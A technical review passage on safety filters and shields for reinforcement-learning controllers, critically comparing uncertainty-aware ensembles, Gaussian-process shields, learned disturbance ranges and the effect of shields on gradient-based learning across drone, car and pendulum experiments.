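Some designs learn the whole model. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble of five neural networks trained on the same data. Each network predicts the next state and the variance of the noise around it. The networks' predictions should be similar where data is plentiful and tend to differ where it is scarce.

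The UPSi filter measures certainty as the noise variance divided by the sum of the noise variance and the variance between the networks, averaged over the state variables. If the noise variance is 0.01 and the variance between the networks is 0.001, the certainty is 0.91. A plan must satisfy the usual safety constraints and keep its certainty above a threshold at every step. Without the threshold, the optimiser could pick a plan that looks safe only because the model is wrong about it.

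UPSi predicts the planned trajectory with the networks themselves, so it keeps the nonlinear effect of the planned actions. It linearises only the spread of possible states around that trajectory, which it encloses in an ellipsoid. The error of this step is at most

½ℓ(r + q)² + ℓ_L √ε √(r² + q²)

r is the largest distance between a state in the ellipsoid and the plan, and q is the largest correction by the feedback controller. The constant ℓ limits how fast the slopes of the dynamics can change, so the first term is the Taylor bound. The second term accounts for noise whose strength may vary with the state and action. The constant ℓ_L limits that variation, and √ε is the largest size of the noise before scaling. The filter enlarges the ellipsoid by this bound at every step.

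Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the ellipsoids contain every reachable state. The proof assumes that wherever the networks are certain, they have negligible bias and never underestimate the noise. But five networks can agree and still be wrong, for example if they all lack the same input. The proof also needs ℓ and ℓ_L, which describe the real dynamics and are often unknown when the model has to be learned.

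The theorem was checked in 100,000 simulations of a cart balancing a pole, and the ellipsoids contained the simulated states throughout. The simulations used constants assumed to be known, networks trained on ample data and planned actions all set to zero, so the test provides little evidence about large or unusual actions.

The version that they used during reinforcement learning drops the linearisation bound and the feedback controller, and requires certainty only along the planned trajectory. Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up the formal guarantee. They compared it in simulation with XMPSC, an earlier filter for network ensembles:

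| System | Steps without a solution, UPSi | Steps without a solution, XMPSC | Average solving time, UPSi | Share of the predicted distribution inside the ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.04% | 0.56% | 0.04–0.10 s | 70% |
| Cart and pole | 0.75% | 7.15% | 0.27–1.7 s | 95% |
| Drone, 12 state variables | 0.42% | 0.65% | 10–26 s | 40% |

UPSi also violated fewer constraints during training while earning similar rewards. The improvement was larger for the cart and the drone than for the pendulum. But an ellipsoid that holds 40% of the predicted distribution leaves out most of it, and ten seconds per command is too slow to control a drone.

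### Recovery with Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a regression method that returns a prediction together with its uncertainty, which grows with distance from the training data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses Gaussian processes to extend Bastani's model predictive shielding to unknown dynamics. The shield computes an ellipsoid of likely states for each step under the backup controller, instead of simulating a single trajectory. It allows an action if all the ellipsoids lie in the safe region and the last also lies in a set where the backup controller can keep the system indefinitely. The designer has to supply both the backup controller and this set.

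The shield calculates the mean and covariance of the next state from the learned nonlinear model, without linearising it, and then treats the result as Gaussian. This approximation loses information about curvature. For instance, a drone sinks whichever way it tilts, so its height has a lopsided distribution, which a symmetric Gaussian can't represent.

The safety theorem assumes that such asymmetry is negligible and that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. Goodall and Belardinelli tested the first assumption with 5,000 samples per step and consider it broadly confirmed. The cart-pole and one-dimensional road models passed most of the tests. The models for the obstacle tasks failed the symmetry test at every step from 12 to 20. By step 20, their skewness was four to five times what a Gaussian sample of that size would show on average. The asymmetry is mild, and the approximate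 sampling may have caused some of it. But the shield is meant to achieve failure probabilities of about 1 in 100,000 per step, which depend on the far tails of the distribution, where a small asymmetry matters most.

The size of the ellipsoids is another weak point. The formula takes their radius from the one-dimensional normal distribution, which is correct for the chance of crossing one flat boundary at one moment. But with four state variables, an ellipsoid of that radius contains 99.89% of a Gaussian, not 99.999%.

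In tests at the end of training, the shielded controller had no violations in any of ten simulated environments. It had some early in training, before the model's uncertainty estimates had become reliable. In the largest environment, a hopping robot with 11 state variables, the shield intervened at every step. The robot stayed upright and collected the full reward for doing so, but the backup controller was choosing every action. Speed is also a problem. With 1,000 data points, checking one cart-pole action over 20 steps took 1.7 seconds.

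### A drone that learns its disturbance in flight

Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, keep a simple known model and learn only the disturbance. They flew a small quadrotor, a Crazyflie 2.1, through an artificial canyon that narrowed towards its end. Air pushed down by the rotors bounces off the walls, so the disturbance grows as the drone flies further in.

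After each step, the system computes

w = x_next − f(x, u, 0)

which is the difference between the measured state and the prediction without disturbance. A regression model takes the recent states, actions and disturbances and predicts the mean and standard deviation of the disturbance over the planning horizon. The shield uses the mean plus or minus three standard deviations as the range. It then computes reachable sets with zonotopes and a linearised model. An action passes if its reachable set misses the walls and the drone could return from there to its current state. Otherwise, a conventional linear controller takes over.

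The team made five flights with this method and five with a fixed worst-case range. In the canyon, the shield classified 63.1% of actions as safe with this method, up from 25.0% with the fixed range, so the learned controller got far more practice. These percentages don't show how many of the additional approvals were correct, because they are based on the shield's own classifications.

Three standard deviations cover 99.7% of a Gaussian, so at the drone's 50 steps per second, a single component of the disturbance would fall outside even a perfectly estimated range about once every seven seconds. Hadjiloizou and colleagues also point out that the method doesn't cover a sudden push by a person.

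### Neglected terms in the disturbance range

Hadjiloizou and colleagues warn that linearisation can invalidate the guarantee. They propose tightening the limits on actions and states, and mention bounding the Taylor remainder as an alternative.

Many designers instead let the disturbance estimate cover the neglected terms. If f in the formula for w is the linear model, each measured w contains the linearisation error as well as the wind, and the learned range grows to include both. If f is the full nonlinear model, w doesn't contain the linearisation error, and the shield has to account for it in some other way. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) similarly puts the entire model mismatch for a cart-pole, a chemical reactor and a quadrotor into the disturbance set.

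This works as long as the neglected term stays within the range seen in the data, for example in slow, repetitive flight. In the canyon, the drone's target moved forward only 5 cm at a time, and the drone had to settle before the next move. Training also pulled the learned controller towards the conventional controller's actions. Successive actions were therefore probably similar.

Wind doesn't depend on what the controller is about to do, but the linearisation error does. The drone's sideways acceleration is roughly the thrust divided by the mass, times the sine of the tilt. Linearised around hovering, it becomes g times the tilt in radians, whatever the thrust. The following values leave out the wind:

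| Action | True sideways acceleration | Linear prediction | Neglected term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, thrust 30% above hovering | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tilted by 10 degrees, hovering thrust | 1.70 m/s² | 1.71 m/s² | −0.01 m/s² |
| Both together | 2.21 m/s² | 1.71 m/s² | 0.50 m/s² |

Suppose the recent flight contains only the actions in the first two rows. The linear model then looks almost perfect, and the learned range reflects little more than the wind. If the controller now proposes both changes together, after half a second the drone is 6 cm further to the side than the linear model predicts, which can be enough to hit the wall in a narrow canyon.

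The regression model of Hadjiloizou and colleagues can't account for this, because its inputs end with the previous action. Two actions proposed in the same state get the same disturbance range, even if one is a small correction and the other a sharp turn. More data from ordinary flight would only narrow the range. The estimate is therefore least reliable for a sudden, unfamiliar action, which is also when a shield is most needed.

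The linearisation error comes from a known formula, so the designer need not learn it. The designer can compute w with the full nonlinear model, so that w contains only wind and model error. A separate bound can then cover the linearisation error over every action the shield may approve. If the tilt stays within 5 degrees and the thrust within 10% of its hover value, the neglected sideways term never exceeds 0.09 m/s², and a fixed allowance of that size is enough.

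Model error can also depend on the action, as with the stronger actuator at the beginning of this section, and there is no formula for it. The ensembles and Gaussian processes described above have an advantage because they take the proposed action as an input, so their uncertainty can rise when the action is unlike anything in the data. A designer who uses a fixed disturbance range has to record large actions and combinations of actions somewhere they can do no harm.

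## What the experiments show

Kochdumper and colleagues tested their shield on a physical model racecar, in simulated road traffic, and on two simulated quadrotors. They report no collision or constraint violation in any shielded run. It is harder to judge how much of this success comes from the nonlinear terms.

### The racecar and road traffic

The racecar had to drive past an obstacle to a goal area. It detected its surroundings with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. The shield enclosed the measured points in polytopes and treated these as unsafe. The learned controller had trained on four similar maps without the shield. On its own, it drove the car into the obstacle, but with the shield the car went around and reached the goal. The optimisation took 0.14 seconds on average.

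Kochdumper and colleagues present one path with the shield and one without, and do not report the number of runs. The test shows that the method works on a real machine with a modest processor, but it provides little evidence about reliability.

The traffic test is much larger. It uses a simulated BMW 320i in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of benchmark problems for automated driving. This controller had also trained without the shield.

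| Version | Collisions | Goals reached | Average optimisation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10 (0.5%) | 1,907 (95.35%) | – |
| Shield | 0 | 1,925 (96.25%) | 0.043 s |
| Shield with constraint grouping | 0 | 1,924 (96.20%) | 0.035 s |

In one scenario, the unshielded car changes lanes too early and hits a truck beside it. The shielded car changes lanes slightly later and reaches its goal.

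The controller was already fairly safe, so the collision comparison is based on ten scenarios. If the 2,000 scenarios were a random sample of traffic, finding no collisions in them would show with 95% confidence that the true collision rate is at most about 0.15%. The proof gives a stronger guarantee, but only while the other drivers follow the assumed rules.

The shielded car also reached the goal in 18 more scenarios. The unshielded car crashed in at most ten of these. In at least eight, it neither crashed nor reached the goal, and Kochdumper and colleagues don't explain why the shield helped there.

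### The two quadrotors

The planar quadrotor had to follow a path that ran partly through the unsafe region, so accurate tracking conflicted with safety. Kochdumper and colleagues trained three controllers. One received no information about the constraints, another lost reward whenever it violated them, and the third trained with the shield.

The shielded controller was the only one that never violated a constraint during training. It converged after 400,000 steps, as did the controller that ignored the constraints, so the shield didn't speed up learning. The controller with the penalty learned more slowly, converging after 2 million steps, and still entered the unsafe region after training.

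Adding the shield to the first controller after training was enough to keep the quadrotor safe, but the quadrotor flew less smoothly than it did with the controller trained with the shield. Corrections were fast, averaging 4 milliseconds each, mainly because the safe region was convex, so the solver did not have to choose between different sides of an obstacle.

Kochdumper and colleagues compared their own shield with the RTS safeguard on a three-dimensional quadrotor, using the task and trained controller from Shao and colleagues. The quadrotor flew through 100 simulated tunnels, each 100 m long and filled with random boxes. Both shields intervened in 5,078 of 5,760 steps, or 88%. The average correction was 1.13 m/s with the new shield, about 7% less than the 1.22 m/s with RTS.

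The nonlinear terms can't explain this difference, because the planning model has none that involve the action. With time τ scaled so that the quadrotor reaches its peak speed at τ = 1, the planned speed in each direction is

v + aτ − (2a + 3(v − u))τ² + (a + 2(v − u))τ³

Here v and a are the speed and (scaled) acceleration at the start, and u is the peak speed that the controller chooses. The action appears only in 3uτ² − 2uτ³, which is linear in u, so a linear prediction of its effect is exact.

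The search method is a more likely cause. RTS can only return an action from its random sample, which is unlikely to include the closest safe action. Both shields intervened the same number of times, which fits this explanation because it suggests that they rejected the same proposals and differed only in the actions they substituted. Kochdumper and colleagues argue that smaller corrections improve the quadrotor's chances of completing its task, but they don't give completion rates for this test.

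### What a linear version might have done

None of the four tests includes a run in which the same shield uses linear instead of polynomial reachable sets. Only the planar quadrotor test used the full polynomial constraints to correct actions. For the racecar, the traffic scenarios and the three-dimensional quadrotor, the shield used simplified linear or quadratic constraints to save time.

By a rough calculation, a linear model of that quadrotor would be off by at most 2.5 cm in height and 1.7 cm sideways over the half-second horizon. This assumes that the quadrotor starts level and at rest, and that the model is linearised around the middle of the allowed thrusts. Over the same half-second, changing the total thrust moves the quadrotor up or down by as much as 12 cm, and tilting moves it sideways by as much as 15 cm. A linear shield with margins as large as these errors would probably have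 kept this quadrotor safe too, but somewhat farther from the boundary. The errors would be larger with a longer horizon.

No published experiment seems to run one shield with both kinds of prediction and count violations, interventions and computing time. The intervention counts would be easy to misread, because after the two versions first correct an action differently, they visit different states and their counts no longer refer to the same decisions. Recording the states and proposed actions once and giving the same list to both versions would avoid this problem.

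The closest evidence comes from the simple robot in the *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm* study, where a condition linear in the action failed and a prediction for the end of the time step succeeded. The effect depends on the system. In the work of Fang and colleagues, linearisation error hardly changed the size of the tubes for a satellite but roughly doubled it for a robot pushing a block.

#### Filters with linear conditions

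Some recent experiments include a filter with a linear condition, but they also change other things. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a quadrotor that flies a vertical loop with a radius of 1.5 m while flipping through 360 degrees. The loop starts at 4.5 m/s, and a ceiling at 3 m cuts off its top half metre. One competing method, CBF-RL, uses a barrier condition that is linear in the action. With its filter on, CBF-RL was 100% safe despite the flip, as was the paper's own method.

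CBF-RL followed the loop much less accurately. The paper attributes this to its own method permitting a larger set of states near the ceiling than CBF-RL does. The linear condition did as well on safety here, and the worse tracking seems to come from the choice of safe set rather than from linearisation error. The result is also weak evidence about linear predictions over half a second or more, because a barrier condition concerns only the present rate of change.

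*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets a different kind of linearity from a Koopman model, which describes a nonlinear system through a longer list of quantities computed from the state, chosen to evolve approximately linearly. For a turning car, the list might include the sine and cosine of the heading. In tests on six control tasks, the system never violated a constraint that the filter protected.

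The filtered controller did less well on a simulated walking robot, which broke its speed limit on 2.4% of steps. A controller trained with a simple penalty had no violations on that task. On a three-dimensional quadrotor, the filtered controller violated constraints on 6.3% of steps when stabilising and 12.6% when tracking, close to the rates without a filter. The paper links the quadrotor's violations during training to constraints that the filter did not include, so they are not evidence that the linear model failed. The experiments did not compare the filter with a nonlinear version of it, so it is unclear how much the linear model contributed to the results on any of these tasks.

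#### The cost of a nonlinear check

Checking one plan with a nonlinear model takes much less computation than searching for the best plan. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) trains a network to propose whole plans and adds a filter that can fall back on the previous plan. Violations occurred in 0.6% to 7.0% of episodes without the filter and in none with it under nominal conditions. Continuing the old plan took about a tenth of a millisecond, and the paper describes the extra computation needed to generate and check a new one as modest. For a robot arm, solving the full nonlinear problem took between 5.7 and 39 milliseconds, depending on the horizon length.

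The same experiment shows why a count of interventions can mislead. The filter rejected even safe plans if they didn't reduce the task's cost function enough. The arm used 4.4% of the network's proposals under a strict version of this rule and 97.1% under a more tolerant one.

### How a corrected action affects learning

The action aliasing described earlier makes learning harder because unsafe proposals that the shield corrects to the same action all earn the same reward. For the car facing a wall, the shield turns a speed command u into min(u, 0.47), which has a slope of 1 for safe commands and 0 for unsafe ones. Many learning algorithms improve a controller by following slopes, so they get no guidance from commands above 0.47. With several actions, projection removes only the part of the signal perpendicular to the boundary, so the car could still learn to steer better while its speed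 command stayed too high.

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of including the shield in training:

- **Safeguarding the environment** treats the shield as part of the outside world. The learning algorithm sees only its own proposal and the resulting reward. A second network, the critic, estimates how much future reward each proposal will bring, and has to discover the shield's effect from data.
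- **Safeguarding the policy** treats the shield as the last layer of the controller. The critic rates only safe actions, and the algorithm differentiates through the shield's optimisation problem to find out how a change in the proposal would change the safe action.

The best achievable return is provably the same in both cases. Some algorithms, such as A2C, which samples actions from a learned distribution and uses a critic that rates only states, also make identical updates. The results differ for TD3, whose controller always gives the same action in the same state.

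When the shield is part of the policy, every update for an unsafe proposal includes the shield's zero slope. When the shield is part of the environment, a perfect critic would also be flat beyond the boundary, but real critics are inaccurate and usually have some slope there, which can be enough for the controller to keep improving.

#### The results with TD3

Markgraf and colleagues ran TD3 on four simulated tasks, with seven training runs for each version. They also tried remedies for aliasing. When the shield was part of the environment, they subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction. When the shield was part of the policy, they either added the squared size of the correction directly to the training objective or trained another critic to predict the total of future penalties.

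The table gives average returns, where values closer to zero are better. For versions with a remedy, it shows the best result among four penalty weights and, for the policy, the better of the two remedies. The last column compares computing times without a remedy.

| Task | Environment | Policy | Environment with remedy | Policy with remedy | Time for policy relative to environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
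| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 | 6.0 |
| Balancing a quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 | 12.0 |
| Navigating among obstacles | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 | 3.6 |
| Managing a building's energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 | 12.3 |

Without a remedy, putting the shield in the environment was clearly better than putting it in the policy on three tasks, and several runs with the shield in the policy never converged. With the remedies, at least one of the improved policy versions always matched or beat the environment version with a penalty in statistical tests. However, the best weight for both improved versions was picked afterwards, which makes their results look better, and the returns varied widely. For the quadrotor, the standard deviations were above 10, so returns of −42.8 and −44.3 are practically equal.

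Safeguarding the policy took 3.6 to 12.3 times as long, because the software had to differentiate through an optimisation problem at each update. This is a lot of extra computing time for a small increase in return.

#### Penalties that work too well

A penalty can reduce interventions and still make the controller worse. On the quadrotor task, the largest penalty weight cut interventions from 194 to 46 per episode and improved the return. On the pendulum task, the same weight eliminated interventions, but the return fell from −11.5 to −45.5. Interventions were already very rare on that task, so there was little for the penalty to reduce.

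Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem with a fixed penalty for each intervention. In a simulated navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect on how often the shield intervened. At 0.1, the controller learned to avoid the shield above all else and performed much worse at its task. They preferred to replace or project actions that would otherwise trigger the fail-safe controller.

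### Exact gradients through a shield

The loss of slope is most obvious when the learning algorithm can compute exact gradients. A differentiable simulator calculates how the reward would change with a small change in the action, instead of estimating this from many trials. With a shield in between, the chain rule gives

∂r/∂u = (∂r/∂u_safe) · (∂u_safe/∂u)

where r is the reward, u the proposed action and u_safe the corrected one. If the second factor is zero, the simulator's exact gradient is lost.

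*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares projection with the ray mask, a shield that avoids the zero slope. The ray mask pulls every action towards the centre of the safe set, by an amount proportional to the action's distance from the centre. In the wall example, the safe speeds run from 0 to 0.47, so the centre is 0.235. A proposal of 0.5 becomes 0.47, and 0.48 becomes about 0.45. These results differ, so the slope is no longer zero. But the ray mask also changes proposals that are already safe, for example from 0.4 to 0.38.

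The study trained controllers with SHAC, which uses exact gradients, and with SAC and PPO, which learn from sampled rewards. Each entry is the average return of the runs that converged, out of ten:

| Task and algorithm | No shield | Projection | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, SHAC | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Pendulum, SAC | −14 | −1,083 | −424 |
| Pendulum, PPO | −596 | −10 | −12 |
| Quadrotor, SHAC | −157 | −333 | −251 |
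| Quadrotor, SAC | −1,046 | −338 | −377 |
| Quadrotor, PPO | −1,710 | −402 | −379 |

The same shield helped some algorithms and harmed others. It made PPO far better on both tasks, probably because it kept the pendulum and the quadrotor near the position where they were supposed to balance, so PPO spent less time on hopeless states. SAC's performance collapsed on the pendulum. According to the study, this happened because SAC relies on the probability of the action that the controller chose, but the shield applied a different one.

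For SHAC on the quadrotor, projection made the return about twice as bad. Adding the squared size of the correction to the training objective restored performance to the level of unshielded training. The pendulum has only one action, so projection removes the entire gradient for unsafe proposals. With projection, two of ten pendulum runs never learned the task, compared with one without a shield and one with the extra term.

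Training on the pendulum took 4.5 to 5.1 times as long with projection and 7.5 to 9.9 times as long with the ray mask. The authors used general-purpose optimisation software and expect a custom solver to be faster.

Both this study and that of Markgraf and colleagues used convex safe sets, and their quadrotor shields relied on linearised dynamics. With polynomial constraints, the corrected action can jump between separate safe regions, as it does for the car aimed at the middle of a box. The corrected action has no slope at such a jump, and neither study tested this case.

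### Training with the shield or adding it later

Training with a shield takes longer, but controllers given a shield only after training tend to perform worse. In the looping test of *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, adding the shield only after training kept the quadrotor 100% safe but made its tracking 41% to 45% worse. When the quadrotor trained with the shield and then flew without it, safety fell to 0%, so a controller trained with a shield may come to depend on it.

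A filter sometimes adds little training time. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), training a controller for a drifting car took 16 hours and 43 minutes without a filter and 19 hours and 15 minutes with one, an increase of 15%. The filtered version reached comparable performance in fewer episodes. The paper suggests leaving out the filter after sufficient training if computing time is limited, but this removes the filter's protection, which can go badly, as the looping quadrotor shows.

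In principle, a safety filter need not lower a controller's eventual performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the ideal filter that Hsu and colleagues describe, which intervenes only when necessary. This filter leaves every safe controller unchanged, so the best safe controller gets the same reward with or without it. No filtered controller can do better than the best safe controller, because every filtered controller is itself safe. In the paper's tests on simulated navigation tasks, filtered training had no violations, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered training.

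The first half of this argument fails if the shield blocks safe actions. Suppose the car earns more reward the faster it drives towards the wall. If the earlier 10 cm allowance for prediction errors is unnecessary, the shield keeps the car about a tenth slower than it could safely drive, however long the controller trains.

A conservative shield can also leave the controller with less to learn from. In Hadjiloizou and colleagues' canyon-flight experiments, the learning algorithm skipped its update whenever the shield rejected an action.
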